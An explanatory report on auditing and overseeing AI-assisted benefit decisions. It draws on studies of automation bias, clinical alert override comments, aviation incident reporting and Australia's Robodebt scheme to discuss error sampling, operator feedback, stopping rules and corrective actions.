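An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the same experiment, also found little overall impact. But it found suggestive evidence that the assessment made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky, which widened an existing gender gap. The assessment had no substantial effect on racial differences.

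The benefits office would have an easier task because its reviewers can judge refusals from the documents, but it would need a large sample. Suppose the error rate is 7% without the AI and 4% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, auditors would have to judge about 900 claims in each group, or three times as many claims in total as in the quarterly audit. At those rates, withholding the AI from 900 claims would also cause about 27 extra wrong decisions. The auditors will reopen all 900 and can correct the errors they find, but claimants would have to wait. This seems acceptable as a one-off test of a new system, but hard to justify every quarter once the AI's effect is clear.

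The experiment mainly measures what the AI adds to the operators. To estimate what the operators contribute, auditors also have to compare the AI's recommendations with the reference judgements.

### What the experiments have found

The clearest evidence of automation bias comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The researchers made the first ten correct to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

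| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The benefits office shouldn't assume that its own operators would do this badly. The review warns against applying the figures directly to practice, and the radiologists were responding to invented suggestions, not to a tool they had used on patients.

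Explanations may not protect people from wrong recommendations either. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Their choices became less accurate when they received wrong recommendations with explanations that were limited but easy to understand. An office that adds a short reason to each AI recommendation should check whether operators then catch more errors or fewer.

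Other people ignore the AI when they should follow it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. About a third had no AI, a third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

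Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI. But even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Participants with an AI earned no more than those without one. Participants were also no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject algorithmic advice, and say they did not observe automation bias.

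The AI still influenced the professionals. They favoured women without an AI, lost this preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic one. A low rate of agreement therefore doesn't mean people are filtering out bad advice. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

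Some operators recognise the system's mistakes. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child-welfare experts who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a similar case at a US child-abuse hotline, where a fault had caused a tool to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In the article's own experiment, however, participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

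*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds substantial gaps in research on how judges respond to AI advice, so the Wisconsin result may not hold elsewhere.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the people in the studies had different information. The hotline staff could compare a score with the call and other records. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues gave the AI and the professionals the same information about applicants. The professionals had little basis for a good override, so departing from the recommendation mostly meant following their own preferences. An operator at the benefits office who can open the original payslip or phone the employer is more like the hotline staff. If the screen shows only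 the figures the AI used, even a diligent operator will find it hard to notice that the system has counted a payslip twice.

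## Collecting feedback from operators

An operator at the benefits office opens a payslip, sees that the system has counted it twice, and overrides the refusal. The auditors review only one override in 16, so they probably won't see this one. If the operator reports the error, the office can start looking for the fault the same afternoon. Operators can also report problems that don't appear in any case file, such as a screen that hides the second page of a document or a manager who dislikes overrides.

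### A reason for each override

The simplest way to collect feedback is to ask operators for a reason whenever they override the system. This covers every override, not just a sample. If a fault causes 30 of the quarter's 3,200 overrides, the auditors' sample of 200 will contain about two of them, but 30 entries of "payslip counted twice" would be hard to overlook.

Hospitals have long collected this kind of feedback. Their software warns doctors about risky doses, allergies or drug combinations, and often prompts them for a reason when they override a warning. Most warnings in the studies below come from fixed rules, not machine learning, but doctors still have to decide whether to follow them.

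Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, read nearly 5,000 comments that staff at a Boston hospital group had typed when overriding alerts. They examined the 120 alert rules with at least ten comments and found that 62 were broken and another 13 could be improved. One rule was supposed to warn about low or missing potassium readings in patients taking the heart drug digoxin. It also produced a warning whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After the hospital fixed it, the number of alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. Comments can expose faults like this even if they have existed since the software was installed, whereas a monitor that looks for sudden changes would miss them. (A rule counted as broken if it had gone wrong even once, so these figures don't show how often the alerts were wrong.)

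Recording a reason takes little time. If it takes 15 seconds, the benefits office will spend about 13 hours a quarter on its 3,200 overrides. Reading the reasons takes longer. At Mass General Brigham, a large hospital system, the responsible team spends about an hour every working day on override comments, plus up to 30 minutes checking patient records, according to *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022).

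A language model could summarise the comments, as *Why do users override alerts?* (2024) proposes for hospital alerts. Someone should still read the originals, because a summary can easily leave out a comment that only one person made. In one case Rubins and colleagues describe, a doctor wrote that a patient had "already received beta blocker". The team found that the alert's list of beta blockers lacked a common one, carvedilol. Once they added it, the alert appeared 97% less often.

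Recorded reasons are useful only if people give real ones. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) analysed 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. In 43% of them, the doctor had selected "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why, and in another 38%, "no overridden reason selected". Doctors typed their own explanation in 0.3% of cases, and about two-thirds of those entries were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh". Yet when pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides, they considered 79% appropriate, so many doctors evidently had a good reason but didn't record it.

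The reason an operator gives for overriding a warning may be untrue, even if it is sensible. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction warnings by the 62 prescribers who overrode them most often. The most common reason, at 44%, was "will monitor as recommended". The researchers checked patients' records for 121 of these overrides, all of which they considered medically appropriate, and found that the prescriber had done the monitoring in only 43. Prescribers who override warnings less often may be more likely to do the monitoring. The same reason accounted for 33% of 6,551 overrides in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, and *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, lists it among the most common reasons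 for overriding interaction warnings.

### Writing the list of reasons

A list of override reasons should include disagreement with the system's recommendation. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes a blood-pressure alert whose listed override reasons, apart from "other", were all things the doctor would do next: repeat the measurement, order a different dose, talk to the patient or review the chart. Doctors overrode the alert in 742 of 1,243 cases. Their disagreements with the recommendation appeared in the 98 comments they typed, which also included complaints that the alert disrupted their work and remarks that another doctor should deal with the problem. Anyone counting only the selected reasons would have concluded that the doctors mostly agreed with the alert but needed more time.

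Lists of reasons also tend to become long and include irrelevant entries. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a study that found 177 different reasons for overriding drug-interaction alerts at ten clinical sites, many of them unrelated to drug interactions.

In *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024) sorted the reasons people override recommendations from patient-centred clinical decision support (PC CDS) into six groups. They collected reasons from 30 articles and another 150 from six organisations. The recommendation may not apply to the patient, may come at a bad time or may rest on weak evidence. The person overriding it may also worry about its effects on health, find that it conflicts with the patient's wishes, or be unable to carry it out. Boxwala and colleagues intend these groups for analysis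 and consider their wording unsuitable for a screen. An organisation should therefore give staff plain descriptions of the reasons and match them to the groups later.

A similar list for the benefits office might look like this:

| Reason on the operator's screen | Example | What the office should check |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a fact wrong | It counted one payslip twice | How the system reads documents |
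| The system didn't have all the information | A letter about a lost job arrived this morning | How quickly new documents reach the system |
| The system applied the wrong rule | It used last year's income limit | The latest update |
| The rules allow an exception | The claimant missed a deadline because she was in hospital | Whether the guidance on exceptions is clear |
| This claim shouldn't have come to me | A pension claim went to the housing team | How the software assigns claims |
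| Something else | The operator explains in a sentence | The explanation |

Operators should be able to add a sentence to any of these reasons, since "a fact wrong" doesn't specify which fact. Making the sentence compulsory probably wouldn't help much. In the study by Slight and colleagues, prescribers who chose "other" were supposed to explain why, but did so in only 18 of 98 cases. The researchers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of the other 80.

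Alsaidan and colleagues recommend removing the option to give no reason. This would make records more complete but not necessarily more accurate, because a doctor in a hurry could pick another option. The benefits office should keep an option such as "no time to explain", because a missing reason is less harmful than a false one. If operators choose it often, the office also learns that they are short of time.

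Asking operators for a reason only when they override the software makes agreeing quicker than overriding. The office can reduce this difference by also asking for a reason for every refusal and for one in 50 grants, chosen at random. The question should have an answer that auditors can check. "Which document decided this claim?" is better than "Why do you agree?" because an operator who never opened the documents will struggle to name one.

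The office also needs to know whether operators read the list. Slight and colleagues list "Will monitor as recommended" first among the options, but they didn't test whether its position made it popular. The benefits office can test this by shuffling the first five reasons each time the list appears and keeping "something else" at the bottom. An operator who reads the list should choose the top reason about a fifth of the time. If the office has a hundred operators, the average one makes 32 overrides a quarter and would choose the top reason about six times. Someone who chooses it 20 times is almost certainly not reading. Thirteen times is weaker evidence, because there is a nearly even chance that at least one of a hundred careful operators would reach that number by luck. Shuffling annoys people who have learned where each reason is, so the office could do it for one quarter a year.

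Finally, auditors should compare the stated reason with the file for each of the 200 overrides they already review. If operators often write "a fact wrong" when every fact was right, the office can't use the totals to decide what to repair.

### Flags on single cases

A flag is a button that lets an operator report a problem with the case on the screen. Unlike an override reason, a flag can be used when the operator agrees with the recommendation but finds the explanation confusing or sees that the claim is in the wrong queue. Auditors reviewing a sample of cases would count such a decision as correct and miss the problem.

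The two hospital systems that Rubins and colleagues studied put a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face on every alert. Clicking a face opened a comment box, and the software attached the details of the case automatically. Comments went straight to the team that maintained the alerts. This helped when someone at one of the hospitals accidentally released a test version of an alert about antidepressants and anaesthesia, which then appeared for every adult patient. Complaints arrived within minutes of the clinics opening, and the team fixed the alert within four hours, far sooner than a quarterly audit would have caught it. The alert appeared in 2,042 patient encounters before it was fixed.

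But staff rarely used the faces. They clicked on one for 0.03% of alerts at the first hospital system and 0.003% at the second, while they wrote override comments on 1.8% and 0.9%. The benefits office would receive about a dozen flags a quarter at the first rate and one at the second. Rubins and colleagues suspect that people wrote more override comments because the comment box was already part of their work. The flags contained more useful suggestions, but only when people added a comment. A frowning face on its own might have meant that someone disliked the alert or the whole computer system.

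Staff may also misunderstand where their comments go. Some typed passwords into the override box, so one team had to build a filter. Others wrote messages such as "implant is MRI compatible", apparently assuming that the scanning staff would see them, but the scanning staff did not. An operator at the benefits office could write "call her before Friday", expecting a colleague to call. The box should state who reads it and when.

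### Surveys, interviews and observation

Override reasons and flags each concern a single case, so they are a poor way to find out about workload, training or pressure from managers. A short anonymous survey of all operators can cover these topics. It could include questions on whether they have time to open the documents, whether they know when they may override, and whether anyone has discouraged them from doing so. For a hundred operators, a ten-minute survey takes about 17 hours of working time, plus the time to write it and read the answers.

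Survey results can be very uncertain when some operators don't answer. Suppose 60 of the hundred operators respond and 15 of them say that their manager discourages overrides. That is a quarter of the respondents, but the share among all operators could be anywhere from 15% to 55%. The busiest and most frightened operators may well be the least likely to answer. Surveys also reveal only the problems their writers thought to ask about.

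Interviews are better for finding unexpected problems. At one small hospital, a user complained about an alert that asked doctors to add a patient's "primary team". The maintenance team contacted the user and learned that the hospital was too small to have such teams, so the alert had been appearing for every patient. The software was working as intended, but its designers had misunderstood how the hospital operated.

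Observing people at work can show how they decide what to check and what support they want, which a list of their corrections would not show. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted a clearer idea of their responsibilities and a chance to talk to other people doing the same job.

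The workshops were short, so they can't show how staff feel after a year of such work. The benefits office could use the same method with its own staff, asking a few operators to decide some claims and then explain how they chose what to examine. An outsider should conduct the sessions, because operators are unlikely to describe their shortcuts to a manager. Twelve one-hour sessions would take an observer a week or two, including the analysis. The sessions can't show how common a problem is, and operators may work more carefully with an observer beside them.

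### Why operators don't report problems

Workload is the most obvious reason. At the Saudi hospitals, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines doctors ordered for inpatients. Doctors can't write a thoughtful explanation three times per prescription, so an entry like "Gjgfh" is understandable. Operators with a daily target for claims also lose time whenever they report a fault, and mostly other people benefit from the report.

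Some people stop reporting faults because nothing seems to happen when they do. Before the paper *Cranky comments*, staff at the Boston hospitals had been writing remarks such as "you are stupid" and "He is on beta blocker!" in a field that was not meant for reporting faults. A student researcher noticed them while studying something else. The teams in the study by Rubins and colleagues try to reply to everyone who comments and explain what they are doing about it, and found that users were often grateful. They didn't test whether replying led to more comments, but it seems likely that it did.

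EDPS notes that operators may also hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later turns out to have been correct.

Several such problems combined in Poland's employment service. Some local managers forbade advisers to override the algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories. The advisers were also overworked and poorly trained, and according to the EDPS, the way results were displayed made it hard for them to judge whether a category suited the person.

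In an office where the manager prohibited overrides, override reasons would have been almost useless, because an adviser who thought a category was wrong but left it unchanged would have had no override to explain. Head office would have seen few overrides and might have concluded that the algorithm worked well. A flag visible to the local manager would have had the same weakness. An anonymous survey or an interview with someone from outside the office would have been more likely to reveal the prohibition.

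Operators can't report errors they haven't noticed, even if they have plenty of time and aren't afraid to report. In the benefits office's test with provisional views, operators made the same mistake as the AI on three claims before seeing its answer. They would not have reported those claims even with a reporting button and a promise of confidentiality, so the office still needs its case sample.

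### Confidential reports of incidents and near misses

Aviation has a reporting system designed for people who fear punishment. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake a few weeks earlier. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

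The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the regulator that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf since 1976. Its staff can call the person who reported a problem to ask questions, then remove names and other identifying details before sharing the report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. NASA also publishes lessons from the reports in a newsletter, so pilots can see that someone reads them.

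In Poland, an adviser who wanted to object to a category might have had to go through the manager who had forbidden overrides. A pilot, by contrast, can report without going through the airline or the regulator, and gains some protection by doing so.

Confidential reports are especially useful for near misses, which are mistakes that someone catches before they do harm. Suppose a benefits operator confirms a wrong refusal, then notices the mistake and reverses it before the letter goes out. If the log keeps only the final decision, auditors who sample this claim will see a correct grant. The operator could report that the "confirm" button is now where the "next page" button used to be.

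The benefits office could send such reports to its internal auditors or to an independent recipient shared with other offices. The recipient shouldn't set the operators' targets or assess their performance. This takes more work than a flag, because someone has to interview the people who report, remove identifying details and protect the original records. In a small team, colleagues may still recognise the case. Removing too much detail makes a report useless, since an engineer can't find a fault without knowing which screen or document was involved. The office should promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report, but exclude fraud from that promise.

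Protecting staff from punishment seems to increase reporting, but the evidence is not conclusive. In 2001, Denmark introduced confidential reporting without punishment for aviation staff, and reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. However, the new law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase can't all be attributed to the protection. The rise in reports also doesn't show that flying became safer.

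Protection probably matters less when people report faults in the software than when they report their own mistakes. The hospital flags included the user's name so that the team could reply, and staff still left more than 2,600 comments. The benefits office can therefore use named flags for misread payslips and keep the confidential channel for problems that could embarrass the operator or a manager.

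### Why a count of reports isn't an error rate

The number of reports depends on how many errors there are, how many of them operators notice, and how many of those they bother to report:

reports = E × d × s + F

Here E is the number of wrong recommendations, d is the share of these that operators notice, s is the share of noticed errors that they report, and F is the number of reports about anything else, such as slow software or a recommendation that was actually right.

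The AI at the benefits office makes 3,824 wrong recommendations a quarter, and operators notice and override 2,720 of them. If they report 2% of those and nothing else, the office receives 54 reports. It then adds a report button to the main screen, operators start reporting 4%, and the office receives 109 reports the next quarter. The auditors find the same error rates as before, 9.6% for the AI and 4.0% for the final decisions, so a manager who concluded from the reports that the system had become twice as bad would be mistaken. The auditors' estimate isn't exact, but their sample would almost certainly have shown a doubling of the 4.0%.

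The number of reports can also fall while the system gets worse. Suppose a faulty update raises the number of wrong recommendations to 5,000, and operators, now busier, notice only half of them. If they report 2% of the 2,500 errors they notice, as they did before the new button, the office gets 50 reports, fewer than the original 54.

Aaron and colleagues tested whether the frequency of comments identifies faulty alerts. They first ranked the 120 rules by the number of comments per alert shown. Only eight of the top 20 rules had a fault, fewer than the 12 or so expected from picking 20 at random. They found more faulty rules, 16 of the top 20, when they ranked the rules by the share of comments with words or punctuation that suggested annoyance.

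Comparing teams by their number of reports is unfair and inaccurate, because a team that files 30 reports may have a worse version of the software than a team that files two, or a manager who encourages people to speak up. If the office rewards teams for filing few reports, operators will report fewer of the problems they find.

Auditors can estimate what share of the AI's errors operators report by checking the errors in the audit sample against operators' reports. Operators correctly overrode the AI in 170 of the sampled claims. If they had flagged four of these, the reporting rate would be about 2.4%, with a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 6%. This estimate is too imprecise for calculating an error rate from the number of reports, but it would show managers that operators report only a small fraction of the errors they catch.

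A sudden rise in reports is still worth checking promptly, even if a new feedback button may explain it. When hospital staff complained about the antidepressant alert, the team needed to read the first few comments and check the alert, which they could do without knowing what share of users had clicked on a face icon.

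## Acting on audit findings and operator feedback

The hospital team that repaired the antidepressant alert in four hours faced an obvious fault and had the authority to fix it. Most reports and audit findings at the benefits office will be less clear. Someone has to work out whether a complaint points to a wider fault, choose a remedy and make sure it happens.

### The review meeting

The office should hold a review meeting soon after each quarterly audit. The chair should be a manager who can suspend the AI system, since otherwise those present can only ask someone else to do it. The lead auditor presents the findings, and at least two operators explain what the reports mean in practice. The person who handles appeals, the person who manages the supplier's contract, and a lawyer or policy adviser who knows the income rules should also attend. The supplier can answer technical questions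 but should leave before the office decides whether to suspend its product.

A few days before the meeting, everyone receives the estimated error rates with their intervals, recent appeal rulings, a list of changes to the system and the rules, and any unfinished actions from previous meetings. They also get the operators' reports, grouped by subject but in the original wording. The results of the meeting can later go into the management review that ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

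Someone should sort the reports every week, because some can't wait for the meeting. If a clerk attached another person's payslip to a claim, the fault affects a single case, and the office can correct it the same day. If the system misreads every payslip from one employer, the fault is recurring, and the people at the meeting need to know how many people it affects. An operator may also object to the policy itself, for example because the income limit seems unfair. The system may be applying that limit correctly, so the objection should go to the policy adviser, who should reply in writing by a fixed date.

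Reports are easy to put in the wrong group. If three payslips are misplaced in a week, a scanner may be mixing up files, even though each report looks like a single-case fault. Whoever corrects a claim should therefore search for similar ones before closing the report. An operator who says that a rule is unlawful may have found the most serious problem, but managers may be tempted to file the awkward warning under "policy" and forget it.

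### From operator reports to a targeted sample

Suppose 14 of the quarter's 54 reports concern people with irregular incomes. The office averages earnings over three months and refuses anyone whose average is above 1,500 euros. A hotel worker earned 600 euros in June, 600 in July and 2,400 in August, so her average was 1,200 and she qualified. The system treated the August payslip as her normal monthly income and recommended a refusal.

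Fourteen reports can't show whether this happens to 20 people a quarter or 500. The regular audit can't show it either, because only about 2,000 of the office's 40,000 claims involve irregular earnings, and a sample of 600 would contain roughly 30 of them. The meeting therefore asks the auditors for a targeted sample. They search for claims in which earnings varied by more than a quarter from month to month and pick 150 at random, whether or not anyone reported a problem. (The search will miss people who are paid in cash and have no payslips, so the result won't cover them.)

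The reviewers judge the 150 claims without seeing the recommendations and find 27 wrong decisions, or 18%. The best estimate is 360 wrong decisions a quarter, with a 95% interval of about 240 to 480 (12% to 24%). In all 27 cases, the operator had accepted a recommendation based on a misread income. Sixty of the 150 claims had been refused, 24 of them wrongly.

The auditors should report this result separately, because adding the 150 claims to the regular sample without weighting them would raise the office's overall error rate from 3.96% to 9.2%.

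If the regular audit finds a cluster of errors that nobody reported, the office can also ask operators whether they had noticed anything odd about those claims. If operators say the system is too harsh on students but auditors find only three errors in 150 student claims, the operators may be objecting to the rule on student income rather than to how the system applies it. The office should tell operators what the sample showed, whether or not it supports their reports.

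### The decision, the owner and the deadline

A corrective action is a recorded change that removes the cause of a finding, with an owner, a deadline and a later check. For irregular incomes, the record might look like this:

| Action | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Stop showing recommendations on claims with irregular income | System manager | 5 May |
| Reopen last quarter's 800 or so refusals in this group | Head of claims | 31 July |
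| Find out when the fault began, and reopen earlier refusals if necessary | Lead auditor | 31 May |
| Make the system average three months of earnings | Supplier, with the system manager accountable | 30 June |
| Show all three payslips next to the recommendation | Supplier, with the system manager accountable | 30 June |
| Judge a new random sample after the repair | Lead auditor | 30 September |

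Each owner should be a named person rather than a department, so that someone can explain any missed deadline at the next meeting. Reopening the refusals would take about 800 hours, but the sample suggests that around 320 of the people refused were entitled to money. If the fault is a year old, the office would have some 3,200 refusals to reopen.

Before the supplier turns on the new version, the office can test it on the 150 claims for which the auditors already know the right answers. The supplier shouldn't see those answers, because it could then tune the system to get these particular claims right.

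The repeat sample must come from claims that operators decided after the repair, and it must be large enough to show whether the repair worked. If the office wants to be 95% confident that the error rate in this group is now below 5%, a sample of another 150 claims can contain at most two errors. Even if the repair had cut the true rate to 2%, that sample would have only a 42% chance of passing. A sample of 300 could contain up to eight errors, and the same repair would pass about 85% of the time. If the auditors find five errors in 300, they can close the action. If they find 20, the recommendations stay off while the office looks for another cause.

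### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reopen past cases | A fault has cost people money or rights, and the office can find the affected group | It takes staff away from new claims |
| Change the interface | Operators could have caught the error but the screen hid the evidence | A crowded screen can make other errors harder to see |
| Retrain operators | Operators misunderstand a rule or the system's weaknesses | It does little for operators who have no time to check |
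| Change the model or its threshold | The system keeps making the same mistake | A new version can bring new faults |
| Return to manual work | The error rate is too high while a repair is under way | People make mistakes too, and the office needs enough of them |
| Withdraw the tool | The method is unlawful, or repairs keep failing | The office needs a permanent replacement |

Most findings call for more than one of these responses. Repairing a model only helps future claimants, so the office also has to reopen the claims of people it has already refused.

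Managers often suggest retraining first because it is cheap and doesn't require changing the system. It works best when it is specific. EDPS recommends showing operators real examples of the system's failures and how to respond to them, and cites research in which experiencing failures directly reduced automation bias. Operators at the benefits office could practise on the 27 wrong decisions. But if their screen shows only the latest payslip, training them to look for the other two will help less than putting those payslips on the screen. EDPS also warns that small design choices, such as a recommendation's colours, can lead people to accept it too quickly.

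The threshold is the score at which the system recommends a refusal. If the score is the estimated probability that a claimant is ineligible, the office could raise the threshold from 50% to 80%. That would mean fewer wrong refusals but more wrong grants, which may be worthwhile when a refusal leaves someone without money for food. It wouldn't have helped the hotel worker much, because a system that misreads someone's income can give an eligible claimant a very high score.

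Manual work isn't automatically safer. When the office recorded operators' provisional views, they were wrong on 7% of claims before seeing the AI's answer and under 4% after. Turning the whole system off would therefore probably increase errors, but turning it off only for irregular incomes, where 18% of decisions are wrong, would probably reduce them. Operators' error rate on those claims may be higher than their overall 7%, because the claims are harder than most.

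### Setting tolerances and stopping rules in advance

A stopping rule specifies which results require the office to suspend all or part of the system, and who must do it. The benefits office could decide to investigate any group of claims with an estimated error rate above 5%, and to turn off recommendations for a group if the whole 95% interval lies above 5%. The interval for irregular incomes starts at 12%, so under this rule the office would turn off recommendations for that group. Some errors are too serious to judge by their rate. For example, a single refusal based on a stranger's medical file might be enough to suspend automatic document matching.

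The office needs to write these rules before it sees any results, because afterwards everyone knows which rule would produce the answer they want. Since the overall estimate is below 5% but its interval extends above 5%, a manager could argue for keeping the system and a critic for stopping it. By the time the results arrive, the office may also have promised savings to a minister or let experienced staff go, which makes bad news harder to accept.

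Applying the stopping rule more often makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose auditors apply it to a fresh sample every week, and the true error rate is exactly 5%. Each check has about a 2.5% chance of stopping the system by bad luck, so the chance of at least one false alarm over 13 weeks is about 28%. The office could accept that risk, or it could apply the stopping rule once a quarter and use weekly results only to decide whether to investigate.

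No rule will cover every problem, so managers should be free to stop the system earlier than the rule requires. If they want to keep it running after the rule requires a stop, they should have to give written reasons to someone outside the project, who can approve a short extension.

A stopping rule also depends on having another way to do the work. The ICO suggests agreeing how long to use a fallback while developers repair the system, and being ready to move to a manual or hybrid process, such as automated processing followed by a manual check. If deciding a claim without a recommendation takes 20 extra minutes, the 2,000 claims with irregular income need about 670 more hours a quarter, or one and a half full-time operators. All 40,000 claims would need about 30 operators, and an office that has already cut those jobs can't, in practice, stop using the system.

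### Training the AI on operators' corrections

If a supplier retrained its model to give the answers operators chose in their overrides, the model would also learn the operators' mistakes. At the benefits office, 480 of the 3,200 overrides, or 15%, were wrong. At the second office, where operators mostly replaced correct recommendations with wrong ones, 2,800 of 3,200 were wrong. If the supplier pooled the overrides from both offices, 51% of them would be wrong.

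Accepted recommendations have the same problem, but it is harder to see. The office's operators accepted 1,104 wrong recommendations, and a model trained on them will learn its own errors as correct answers. Scattered mistakes may do limited damage in a large set of examples, but the errors on irregular incomes all come from the same misreading, so training on them would reinforce it.

The ICO treats reviewer error as a separate risk because reviewers can introduce errors that the AI would not otherwise have made. It expects providers and deployers to keep separate human review processes, and organisations to test the review process on a sample of decisions. It also suggests using tools to detect errors that reviewers have introduced. The ICO doesn't specify how to separate the provider's and deployer's reviews. A sensible arrangement would let the office's correction settle the claim, while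 the supplier independently checks whether the correction is good enough to learn from.

The supplier could train only on overrides that a second reviewer has confirmed. It should also record which decisions went into each version of the model. If it emerges that an operator misunderstood a rule for six months, the supplier can remove that operator's decisions and retrain. Auditors' reference judgements are more reliable training examples, but the office should hold some back for testing.

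### Robodebt

Treating one month's income as typical is a small version of the error behind Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI. It compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person didn't explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period.

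Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and lived on benefits alone for the other half. Averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight of the year. If that was more than a person could earn without losing benefits, the system calculated an overpayment for every fortnight they were unemployed. Australian law based entitlement on what people actually earned each fortnight, and government lawyers had pointed this out in 2014.

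A royal commission investigated the Robodebt scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview of its findings. The Department of Human Services fully launched the online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating its pilot. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by the campaign group Self Employed Australia, includes the commission's calculation from the pilot that 60% of planned reviews could be expected to end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Officials measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and nobody had set an error rate that would stop the launch.

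Staff did warn the department. In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, complained to her supervisor and an internal help desk that the department was asking staff to ignore evidence that people owed nothing. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that she called this "a fraudulent act" and lists many similar warnings. Briefings to the minister that year left out the staff's concerns. In February 2017, Taylor wrote directly to the head of the department. Senior officials met her and assured her they were considering her suggestions, The Canberra Times reported, but she retired that July convinced that nothing would change.

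By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging. The commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. The scheme continued until November 2019. The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

The department treated a recurring fault as a series of single cases. When members of an appeals tribunal set debts aside because averaging alone couldn't prove them, the department carried out each order but otherwise ignored the rulings. When a whistleblower described several system errors to a journalist in January 2017, the department publicly called the claims incorrect but introduced a manual check, which the commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the concerns were valid. Outside scrutiny also failed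 because officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, and ministers then used the Ombudsman's 2017 report to defend the scheme.

Taylor's claim reached the top of her department, but nobody there had to investigate it or answer it with evidence, so a better reporting channel would not have been enough. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that managers have constructive processes to review and respond to staff feedback. It also recommends a system for bringing tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues to senior officials, and asks the government to consider a body with the power to audit automated decisions. A stopping rule might have helped in 2015, when officials could still have delayed the launch without admitting a scandal. Officials who were prepared to mislead the Ombudsman would have been less likely to obey one in 2017.

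The consequences for individuals came much later. An official taskforce found that 12 public servants had breached their code of conduct a total of 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. One finding concerned a culture that kept people from properly raising problems. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) concluded that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

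### Two agencies that changed course

The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the recommendations it counted, at least in principle. Two years later it introduced another system with a similar weakness. The Integrated Assessment Tool determines how much home care older people receive, and from 1 November 2025 assessors could no longer override its results. Brown reports in *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* that more than 1,000 people asked for a review and that the government agreed to let humans overrule the tool.

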